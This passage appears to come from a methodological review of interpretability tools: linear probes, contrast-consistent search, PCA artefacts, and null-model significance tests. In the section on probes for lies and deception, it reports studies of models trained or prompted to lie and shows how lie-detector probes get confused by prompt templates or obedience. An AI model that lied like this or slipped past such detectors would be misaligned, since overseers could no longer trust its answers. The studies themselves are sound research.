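Once the labels were right, a linear probe was enough. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that we should expect this from a transformer. Attention heads multiply activations by fixed matrices to move information between positions, and the unembedding matrix multiplies the final activation. Suppose one of these operations detects a feature, such as a reference to France, by computing $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation and $w$ is a fixed vector. Two activations that must produce the same output can then differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. The information the operation uses must therefore lie along the single direction $w$, whether the text names France or calls it the country of the Eiffel Tower.

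The argument is correct, but it applies only to "communicable" features, which by definition a linear reader can recover. The theorem therefore doesn't establish which features are linearly readable.

Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%, compared with about 1% for guessing. In some runs the network still arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded. The network therefore didn't need the circular, linearly readable arrangement once its output layer was nonlinear.

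They also predict that the activation for a word such as "France" points in the direction of the feature, so that it can classify sentences that only hint at the country. On Llama 3 8B, this method reached 84% accuracy on six classes of animal. But the figures come from the best attention head in each model, so they overstate how well a typical head does. GPT-2 Small's best head scored 25% on the animals, where guessing gives 17%. If its 144 heads guessed independently on 300 sentences, the best would score about 22%.

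If the argument holds for a property, a successful linear probe is unsurprising, because anything the model outputs, or passes between positions through these matrices, has to be linearly readable at that point. A failed linear probe is more informative, but only about the labels used. In Othello, the failure for colour is consistent with a network in which nothing needs to read colour directly, and it would have been a mistake to infer that the network had no information about where the black discs were. Saurez and colleagues also exclude from the argument features that work through nonlinear steps, such as the matching of queries and keys in attention. A successful linear probe does not show that the model uses the property, because a probe can also find information that no part of the model reads.

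### Looking for truth without labels

If labels can mislead, one response is to do without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction that represents truth by using only the logic of true and false. The researcher turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe gives them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training minimises

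$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second penalizes outputting 0.5 for everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method's inventors expected few features other than truth to have this structure.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for every yes-or-no property of the questions, there is a probe that tracks it with zero loss. For example, a probe can output $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for the others. Its loss is zero because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the probe is always fully confident, so the objective does not favour a probe that tracks truth over this one.

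The proof does not show whether a linear probe could find such a property in real activations. The probe has to give opposite outputs for "Yes" and "No", and swap them depending on the property. Its output is therefore the product of the property and the inserted answer, which takes the place of the turn in the Othello example. A linear probe can succeed only if the network already stores this product along some direction, as it must for truth.

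In practice, CCS can also pick out irrelevant properties. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and ran CCS on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The method had distinguished positive from negative reviews well on the original prompts, but its accuracy fell to chance (50%) on the new ones. Of the 50 probes they trained, which differed only in their random starting weights, many instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

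In a second test, each prompt stated whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This result is harder to interpret than the banana experiment's, because the prompt also said that everyone copies Alice's answers and ended with "I think it is". The speaker could reasonably be expected to repeat Alice's view, so her opinion was the right answer to one version of the question.

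Farquhar and colleagues also found that taking the first principal component of the differences within each pair gave predictions similar to those of CCS. CCS therefore seems to find whatever differs most between the two halves of a pair, which is sometimes truth.

### Probes for lies and deception

Researchers want to use truth probes as lie detectors, but a probe may instead learn to recognise something else that the lies in its training data have in common. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's lies about geography, which then perfectly separated the model's lies from its honest answers about science and history. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt template, which was the same for all the lies, and testing on new topics can't rule this out.

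*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to separate the truth from the answer a model is expected to give. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies would be the same under either label, and we could name it after either one. With a rival, the two labels are opposites, and a probe that follows the expected answer will rank the true bits backwards.

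Jayabahu measured this with AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a perfect reversal. On a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 at the final layer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

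The true bit is the product of the expected answer and the listener's role, so a linear probe couldn't have built it from those two alone. The model's activations must have contained something more, though this could have been a copy of the bit from the prompt, which was readable by layer 4. When an instructed version of the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe stayed at chance until layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. The second probe for the reward-trained model was also trained on about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from separating the labels. Its perfect score also doesn't mean that the model used the direction the probe found. Adding that direction to the model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

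Testing a probe on more data of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. In another experiment, Jayabahu applied two probes to Llama 3.1 8B under one system prompt. The first probe was trained on conversations under that prompt, and the second on conversations under a different prompt. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

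von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found the same weakness in probes from earlier work. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions either as itself or as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, true and false answers both followed the character's prompt. A third test set truth against obedience. The model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to prefer "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, to "[11]".

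| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same request | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

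The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data included questions where the model was told to give the wrong answer, so answering truthfully meant disobeying. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore expected, but its results on the characters are better evidence because it wasn't trained on them. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt.

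The tests also depend on how a lie is defined. von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the one the model gives as an ordinary assistant. A probe that tracks the flat-earther's beliefs would fail by this standard, even if the model does represent those beliefs. They use this definition because a falsehood can mislead a user whatever role the model is playing.

Probing in a different basis does not reliably solve these problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested whether probes work better on sparse autoencoder latents, which should correspond to separate concepts. The latents helped on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement, including when the test data differed from the training data. The latents could also reveal accidental correlations in a dataset, but simpler methods could too.

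### A successful probe with unreadable weights

A probe can also find information that other readouts miss. The logit lens decoded the weights of the importance probes in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* to fragments such as "aea", but the probes could predict which steps a model could do without in its written solution to a maths problem. The researchers labelled the steps by removing them one after another, keeping each removal only if the model could still reach the right answer. On one of the two sets of problems, nonlinear probes identified the necessary steps with 79% to 82% accuracy across five models, and linear probes with 73% to 78%. Guessing would give 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the text, scored 60% or less.

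The random-label control is less useful than it looks. Probes scored 50% on it because the researchers drew the labels separately for each step, so no probe could have predicted them for new steps. Hewitt and Liang's random labels are a harder test because a word has the same label each time it appears. Other controls are more convincing. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points when the model was given a step without the preceding ones, and it was also lower, though still above chance, on a network with random weights. Features of the text such as a step's length and position predicted importance much less accurately than the probes did.

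The logit lens may have failed on these probes for reasons unrelated to what the activations contain. The vocabulary has no obvious token for "the solution needs this step". Probe weights also transform differently from activations under a change of coordinates, so decoding them as if they were activations can give meaningless tokens even for a concept that has a word. A fairer test would decode the difference between the average activations for necessary and unnecessary steps.

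Even so, the probe's success does not establish that the models share a single "importance" direction. A probe on one model's activations predicted which steps another model needed about as well as a probe on that model's own activations. But when the researchers used a linear map to convert one model's activations into another's and reused the second model's probe, accuracy fell to between 50% and 70%. The mapped activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the real ones. A large component common to all activations could alone produce such a high similarity, so the map may have lost the small differences that the probe relied on.

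## When do principal components show structure that any data would show?

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels, so it avoids the mistakes that labels cause in probes, but it turns many unrelated kinds of data into the same few smooth curves. A plot of those curves can look like a discovery about the network.

### What variance and right angles leave out

PCA finds directions at right angles and ranks them by variance. The result depends only on the covariance of the activations, and very different datasets can have the same covariance. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, give three sets of points with identical principal components: a single bell-shaped cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur.

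A network may make little use of a direction with high variance. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and another has a standard deviation of 1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.01 and the second by 10. The first coordinate has 99% of the variance, but the second has 100 times as much effect on the next layer.

Principal components must be at right angles to each other, which causes a separate problem when the directions that represent concepts are not. If two independent concepts vary equally along directions with a cosine of 0.8, the first principal component lies halfway between the two directions and accounts for 90% of the variance. The second follows the difference between them, so neither component corresponds to either concept.

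The choice of prompts also affects the principal components. If 15% of the prompts are in a different format, and the format moves their activations by 5 units, this alone creates a variance of about 3.2 along the direction of the move. If no other direction varies that much, the first component will mostly separate the two formats.

### Smooth curves from a random walk

The best-understood artefact comes from plots of training. Researchers had recorded a network's weights during training, projected them onto the first two principal components, and noticed that these two held most of the variance. It looked as if training followed a simple path through a space with millions of dimensions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what the same plot would look like for a random walk, which adds a new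 random step to its position each time:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t.$$

If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are nearly at right angles. The walk keeps moving in new directions and has no preferred plane. Even so, for a long walk the $k$-th principal component takes a share of the variance equal to

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

That is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The first 12 together take about 95%.

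The position along component $k$ at step $t$ also follows a smooth wave, $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, where $n$ is the number of steps. The first component completes half a wave over the walk and the second a full wave. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. Other pairs form looping shapes called Lissajous curves. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves closely matched these predictions.

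The waves come from a symmetry in time. One can compute the components from a table of inner products between the walk's positions at every pair of times. The inverse of this table has 2 on the diagonal, −1 on either side of it and 0 everywhere else, apart from a small difference at the end. Each row is therefore the previous row moved along by one. Applying such a row to a cosine wave gives

$$2\cos(\theta t) - \cos(\theta(t-1)) - \cos(\theta(t+1)) = 2(1-\cos\theta)\cos(\theta t).$$

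The result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is one of the curves that PCA returns. Its variance is proportional to the reciprocal of the constant, and this reciprocal is largest for the slowest waves. The waves that fit the walk have $\theta = \pi k/n$, and for small $\theta$ the reciprocal is close to $n^2/(\pi^2 k^2)$. Dividing this by its sum over all $k$ gives the formula for $\rho_k$.

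The same argument applies beyond random walks. Any data whose covariance depends mainly on the distance between two points, in time or in space, will have components close to waves. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a similar result for physical systems on a regular grid.

The effect weakens if the data's dependence on earlier positions fades quickly. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied walks in which each step pulls the position back towards a centre by a fraction $\alpha$. Over 1,000 steps, the curves were almost unchanged at $\alpha = 0.0001$ but unrecognisable at $\alpha = 0.1$.

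Over stretches of 1,500 training steps, the share of variance in each principal component of the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, generally matched that of a random walk. The exception was the first component, which had a larger share than in a random walk, especially near the end of training. In a random walk with constant drift, the first component captures the drift and the others behave as they would without it. The excess in the first component is therefore evidence that training moved in a consistent direction, but a random walk alone would explain the smooth curves in the other components.

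The position of a bend can also be informative. In a random walk, the second component always turns around halfway through. Someone who sees the path bend at the midpoint of training shouldn't conclude that the network entered a new stage there, but a bend at 20% would need another explanation. (Shrinking step sizes are one candidate, since they distort the curves as well.)

The same reasoning applies to activations. Each layer of a transformer adds a vector to the residual stream, so one token's activation moves through thousands of dimensions in a few dozen steps. If every layer added an unrelated vector of the same length, the path would still look like a parabola when plotted on its first two principal components. Real layers add vectors of different lengths, which would stretch the curve but not remove it. A suitable control would keep the length of each layer's contribution and randomise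 its direction.

### Migrations and brain rhythms

Geneticists met this problem long before interpretability researchers did. From 1978, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues used PCA to map human genetic variation across continents, and interpreted the gradients and waves as traces of particular migrations. But people who live near each other tend to be more closely related, so gene frequencies change gradually with distance. PCA turns such gradual change into waves whether or not anyone migrated. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) builds the expected similarity between neighbouring places into the analysis to separate it from larger patterns.

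Dyer and Kording discuss a 2023 neuroscience paper by Shinn on "phantom oscillations", which are oscillating components that PCA returns even if nothing in the brain oscillates. They appear when signals are smooth, or when the same brief signal occurs at slightly different times.

The case of shifted signals is easy to follow. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) imagines that every neuron produces the same bump of activity $z(t)$, scaled by $a_i$ and shifted by a small time $\tau_i$. Neuron $i$'s activity is then approximately

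$$y_i(t) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i \tau_i z'(t).$$

The shifts add a second component to data that would otherwise have only one. This component has the shape of the bump's slope, which rises above zero and then falls below it. In that paper's recordings, the second and third components of the decision signal looked like the first and second derivatives of the leading one, and the paper concludes that they were probably artefacts. A language model could produce the same pattern if many of its neurons responded to the same event a few tokens apart.

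Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham proposed a general test in 2017. They generated random data, called surrogate data, with the same averages and the same correlations across times, neurons and conditions as a real recording. Running the whole analysis on both datasets shows whether the structure in the real recording is stronger than these simpler properties alone would produce.

Surrogate data should be as smooth over time as the data being tested. Shuffling the time labels of a random walk leaves the first two components' variance shares at 61% and 15%, because PCA ignores the order of the points, but the components no longer trace smooth curves over time. The unshuffled walk would look highly structured by comparison, even though it is random. Any quantity that rises steadily during the walk would also have a correlation of about 0.99, in absolute value, with the first component.

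### A few very large coordinates

Like smoothness, extreme values in some coordinates can dominate a geometric analysis. The residual stream has such coordinates, probably because of the training algorithm. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how they affect cosine similarity in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, whose activations all had 768 coordinates.

Earlier work had found that in the final layer of GPT-2, the vectors for almost any two words point in nearly the same direction. The average cosine between random tokens was 0.89, but three coordinates supplied 97% of it. In XLNet's second-to-last layer, one coordinate supplied more than 99% of an average cosine of 0.98. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed that layer's dominant coordinate, the recomputed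 cosines explained only 3% of the variation in the originals. Researchers who had used cosines to judge word similarity were therefore measuring a single coordinate.

Setting these coordinates to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the models' predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT. The coordinates' values depended strongly on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text. The experiments covered small models from 2018 and 2019, so removing such coordinates may do more harm in current models.

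PCA normally starts by subtracting the average activation, which removes a constant offset such as the 180 in XLNet but doesn't reduce the variance of any coordinate. If 767 coordinates each have a variance of 1 and the last has a variance of 1,000, the last accounts for 57% of the total variance and becomes the first principal component. Timkey and van Schijndel found the same limit with cosine similarity. Subtracting the average helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also had very high variance.

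Standardising each coordinate, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, worked best. The cosines then agreed better with people's judgments of word similarity in nearly every layer. Earlier researchers had concluded that the last layers lose information about word meaning, but after standardising, those layers did about as well as the middle ones.

Another correction removes the first few principal components. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing seven components generally worked, except in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Some researchers may therefore discard as noise the same components that others plot as their main result. Standardising is not neutral either, because it enlarges coordinates that hardly vary and, like any rescaling, changes which directions come first.

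### Circles and helices in language models

Several recent papers report that language models arrange numbers, dates or positions along curves. The random-walk result helps to identify which features of these curves smoothness alone would produce and which need another explanation.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models represent numbers on a generalised helix, which combines a part that increases steadily with the number and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. If the only structure were that nearby numbers had similar activations, PCA on the numbers 0 to 99 would give waves with periods of about 200, 100, 67 and so on. The steady increase and the period of 100 resemble the first two waves, so they are weak evidence of special structure. The wave with a period of 10 would be the twentieth, and in a random walk it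 would account for only 0.15% of the variance. The shorter periods therefore need another explanation, and decimal digits are an obvious one.

The helix's functions would explain about 8% of the variance even in random vectors for 100 numbers, so a good fit is less convincing than it looks. Kantamneni and Tegmark also intervened on the helix and found that doing so strongly affected the models' answers to addition and subtraction problems. This effect is much better evidence that the models use the helix than the shape of the plot is.

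The months of the year form a circle in many models. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace this to the text in *Symmetry in Language Statistics Shapes the Geometry of Model Representations*. How often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, which is the same kind of symmetry as in the random walk. Because December is next to January, the sequence closes up, and the slowest wave is a sine and a cosine with equal variance. Plotted against each other, these form a circle instead of a parabola. The circle survived when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, which they attribute to other words that also vary with the seasons.

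The circle is therefore real, but any model that preserves these word statistics should have one, whether or not the model uses it. In 2024, Engels and colleagues tested whether models use such circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They intervened on the circular representations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the models used the circles to work out the answers.

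*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model's activations follow a curve as the number of characters in the line grows, and within families of sparse features, each feature responds to a different range of counts. These ranges overlap, so neighbouring counts have similar activations, and PCA would show a smooth, rippling curve whatever the model did with the count. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues therefore used interventions to test their account of the mechanism. They also found character sequences that disrupted the counting, and neither test depends on how the curve looks.

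### Principal components and latents on the same events

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) compared PCA, a sparse autoencoder and probes on the same activations from PolarBERT, a transformer that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in the Antarctic ice. The model condenses each event into 256 numbers. The events are simulated, so the researchers knew the true directions.

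The researchers called an event clean if very few of its light pulses were auxiliary. Auxiliary pulses are ones the detector did not record in full, and they are more likely to be noise. The researchers compared the tenth principal component, which tracked whether an event was clean, with the latents of an SAE. The table gives each readout's AUROC for distinguishing events of the named kind from contrasting ones (0.5 is chance).

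| Kind of event | Tenth principal component | SAE latent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.846 | 0.911 |
| Mostly auxiliary pulses | 0.847 | 0.840 |
| High total charge (bright) | 0.848 | 0.532 |

The same principal component filled all three roles, while the SAE had a different latent for each. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues describe this as PCA combining clean and auxiliary activity that the SAE separates.

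The separation may partly come from the SAE. Clean and mostly auxiliary events are opposite ends of one scale, the share of auxiliary pulses. A principal component can cover this scale by being positive at one end and negative at the other, but an SAE needs two latents because a latent can't go below zero. The broad axis is better supported than its division into two features. The researchers describe a continuous axis of quality and brightness spread over many latents, and when they trained the SAE four times, the clean latent passed all their checks in three runs and the auxiliary latent in only one.

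Probes found information that neither of these latents captured. A linear probe separated the events with the largest direction errors from those with the smallest with a score of 0.925, while a classifier using five basic measurements of the event scored 0.787. No single latent passed the checks for this property. Information about how closely the light followed a straight line was also spread across many latents. A probe on the full activation explained 52% of the variance in this measure, while the best single latent explained 12%. It took 128 latents to reach 90% of what all of them explained together. A researcher who looked only for a matching latent would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the information.

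None of these scores shows what the model uses to estimate direction. Replacing the whole activation with its average changed the estimate by 56 degrees, but removing the clean latent increased the error by only 0.03 degrees. The activation direction to which the estimate was most sensitive had cosines of 0.62 and 0.52 with the first two principal components, and at most 0.15 with any of the validated latents. About 65% of its squared length therefore lay in the plane of those two components, compared with less than 1% for a random direction. In this case, high variance was a better sign than a clear label of what the model used, but only for a minority of events. For the typical event, this activation direction explained almost none of the estimate's sensitivity.

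The result reversed when the researchers trained a second output on the same activations to predict the size of the error. Removing the clean latent now raised the predicted error by about a third, and the effect appeared with all four SAEs.

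## Which null model tests which claim?

Every null model removes some kinds of structure and keeps others, and it can test only claims about the structure it removes. A random walk, for example, is a good control for a smooth curve in a PCA plot but not for a probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test their findings against explicit null models and describes a procedure that works with any readout.

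### A dead salmon and an untrained network

The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment reported in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). The researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels (small volumes of the scan) for a difference between viewing photographs and resting. Sixteen voxels passed the threshold of p < 0.001, and several formed a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity.

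About eight voxels would pass that threshold by chance if they were independent, but Bennett and colleagues had smoothed the images, a standard step that makes neighbouring voxels similar and false positives more likely to form clusters. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a lenient threshold of 25%. They also checked other researchers' work and found that about a quarter of the relevant 2008 articles in the journal *NeuroImage* had not made this correction.

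*The Dead Salmons* repeats the exercise with a randomly weighted BERT. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and tested whether the principal components at each layer correlated with the review's sentiment. Some did, at the 5% significance level. A simple probe on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

Suppose a researcher tests 100 components in each of 12 layers for a relationship with sentiment. At the 5% level, about 60 of the 1,200 components will seem related to sentiment even if none is. Neighbouring layers often have similar activations, so some of these false positives may look like one feature that persists across layers.

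The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.00004, and with 300 sentences the correlation needed to pass it rises from 0.11 to 0.23. This limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, but it can discard real effects. A milder correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies this idea to SAE latents and describes its result as "at most 10%" false positives among 129 discoveries. The guarantee is slightly weaker, because it applies to the average over many repetitions of the study, not to any particular set of 129. The method tests latents against labelled data, so a latent that passes is related to the label, but the model may not use it.

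The random BERT's probe scores above chance because traces of each word's input vector survive the random layers, and the probe can learn that the traces of "terrible" go with bad reviews. This effect is real, so no correction for multiple tests would remove it, but it has nothing to do with training.

### Four ways for a finding to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often lump together. Estimation error is variation due to limited data, random seeds or uncorrected multiple tests, as with the salmon. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as with the linear probe for black and white discs in Othello. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. For example, turning the twelve directions around a circle by 10 degrees doesn't change the error. The fourth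 problem is a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim, such as reporting that a network computes a property because a probe can decode it.

Null models help mainly with the first and last of these. The paper gives a small example of why non-identifiability is harder. Two units, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who looks for the part of the network responsible for the output, by setting everything else to 0, will find that A alone, B alone, and both together each reproduce it perfectly. More data of this kind cannot distinguish these three explanations, and preferring the smallest still leaves A and B tied. Comparison with a random network would not help either, because all three would beat it by the same margin. The researcher can distinguish them by forcing each unit to 1 while the input is 0. Forcing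 A to 1 makes the output 1, which rules out B alone, and forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way. Only the explanation with both units is consistent with both results.

### The test, step by step

1. Choose a statistic that measures the finding, such as a probe's accuracy on new examples.
2. Build $B$ null systems that lack the claimed structure, such as $B$ copies of the network with different random weights.
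3. Run the whole analysis on each one, including any training of probes or dictionaries.
4. Count how many null systems give a value $T_b$ at least as large as the observed value $T_{\text{obs}}$, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If the trained network were no different from the null systems, its value would be equally likely to take any of the $B + 1$ places in the ranking. The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network itself. With 100 null systems, three of which do at least as well as the trained network, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible $p$ is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 null systems are just enough to get below 0.05.

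A researcher who runs many tests needs more random networks. With a Bonferroni correction over 1,200 components, no component could pass at the 5% level without about 24,000 of them. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a steering vector with three kinds of random direction at the 1% level, and first drew 100 directions of each kind. After correction for three tests, the lowest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 3%, so the vector could not have passed however well it worked. They then increased the number to 320.

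*Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes a method from brain imaging that needs less computation. Researchers record only the largest value anywhere in the image from each null run, then compare every observed value with these maxima. For the 1,200 components, we would keep the strongest correlation from each random network. A real component's correlation would then have to exceed the strongest one that a random network produces in an equally wide search. Because the maxima come from complete runs, the method also accounts for components that resemble one another.

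The same reasoning applies when a researcher tries every layer and reports the best. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that ordinary confidence intervals are too optimistic after such a selection. The remedy in the procedure above is to use "accuracy at the best layer" as the statistic and to select the best layer separately for each null network.

Artefacts of this kind can remain even if the null networks have fully random weights, although *The Dead Salmons* says they cannot. A test at the 5% level will still pass up to one random network in 20, so a field that runs hundreds of such tests will still publish some artefacts.

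### What remains of three probing results

The paper's appendix applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null networks for each. On film reviews, linear probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks at the 5% level, although the gap tended to grow in later layers. So at each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks matched the trained one.

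The result shows that above-chance accuracy in this set-up is no evidence of learning. It does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because poorly fitted probes could hide a real difference. The probes had 1,000 sentences for training and testing, and this version of BERT has 768 numbers per activation, so each probe had nearly as many weights to fit as examples.

The second task was to label parts of speech. The probes seemed to succeed throughout the network when compared with a baseline that always chose the most common label. But only the middle layers did significantly better than random networks, and the effects were much smaller.

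For the third task, the researchers revisited Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's well-known claim that language models represent the locations of places linearly. They trained probes on Pythia-160M to predict latitude and longitude from place names. This time the null networks kept their trained embeddings, and only the layers above had random weights. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and probes after the last random layer still explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the null results.

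A difference of twenty-five standard deviations is reliable, but it isn't necessarily large. If random networks all give nearly the same score, even a small improvement will be many standard deviations above them. A probe could read much of the geography from the embeddings, before any layer had run. Those embeddings were trained, so the claim that the model learned where places are may well be right, but the null model tests only whether the later layers added anything.

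### Matching the null to the claim

| Null system | What it keeps | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random weights | Architecture and input text | Training produced the structure |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | The learned token vectors as well | The later layers add to the token vectors |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | The structure appeared later in training |
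| Shuffled labels | Activations and the frequency of each label | The activations are related to the labels at all |
| Random directions of equal length | The activations and the length of the edit | This direction has more effect than an arbitrary one |
| Random rotation of the activations | All information, lengths and angles | The individual axes are special |
| Lens refitted on other text | The activation and the type of lens | The reading does not depend on the fitting text |

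Untrained networks cannot show whether a finding reflects the task a network learned or would appear after any training, so the null set can also include networks trained on other tasks. *PhysSAE* (Patil, R A and Honnavar, 2026) studied small networks that solve equations from physics. One was the Burgers equation, which describes how a wave in a fluid steepens and spreads out, and has a term for the spreading. Any network of this kind computes smooth functions of position and time, and some of those will resemble the spreading term, so the null set included both untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. In a preregistered test, a linear probe on the Burgers network explained 99% of the variance in the term, compared with 15% for the null networks. The architecture and the data grid seem unlikely to explain that difference.

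Comparing a trained network with a partly trained checkpoint tests when the network learned a structure. If the trained network doesn't score higher than the checkpoint, that may only mean that it learned the structure early. A set of 100 checkpoints from one training run also doesn't count as 100 null systems in the formula for $p$, because each checkpoint is a further-trained version of the one before.

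Unlike in the other tests, the claim passes the refitted-lens test if the results agree. This test also needs its own baseline, such as the lenses that He and colleagues refitted on other text in the same language.

### Why a rotation cannot test a linear probe

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used the rotation null to show that single units in a vision network match more concepts than random mixtures of those units do. They also rotated the axes gradually and found fewer matches the further they rotated them.

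A linear probe, however, can compensate for a rotation as it can for any other invertible change of coordinates. If a rotation $Q$ turns every activation $h$ into $Qh$, replacing the probe's weights $w$ with $Qw$ gives every example its old score, because

$$(Qw)\cdot(Qh) = w \cdot h.$$

A researcher who tested an unregularised linear probe against 100 random rotations would therefore get the observed accuracy every time, apart from small differences in training. The formula would give $p = 101/101 = 1$, whatever the network had learned. Adding the usual penalty on the squared size of the weights would not change this, because a rotation preserves length. The result would depend on the axes if the penalty favoured using few coordinates or if the probe were restricted to a single neuron. Rotations also cannot test cosines between activations or the variance shares of principal components,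 because they leave both unchanged.

Rotating the activations while keeping the unembedding matrix fixed can show whether a vocabulary lens finds closer matches than it would if the activations had the same geometry but pointed in different directions.

The result for single units also varies by network. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the experiment on two newer image networks. Rotation again reduced the number of interpretable units in an ordinary ResNet-50. The number did not fall in a modified ResNet-50, measured where no activation function acts on individual coordinates, and it rose in ConvNeXt. Without such a function, the original axes may be no more interpretable than random ones, so a researcher who labels units there should not assume that those units have a special role in the network.

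### Shuffling too much

Shuffling the labels gives the null model that is easiest to build and often easiest to beat. Patil and colleagues rejected it for their physics networks because shuffling a quantity across points in space and time destroys its smoothness. Every smooth quantity they tried therefore beat the shuffled null easily, including quantities unrelated to what a network learned.

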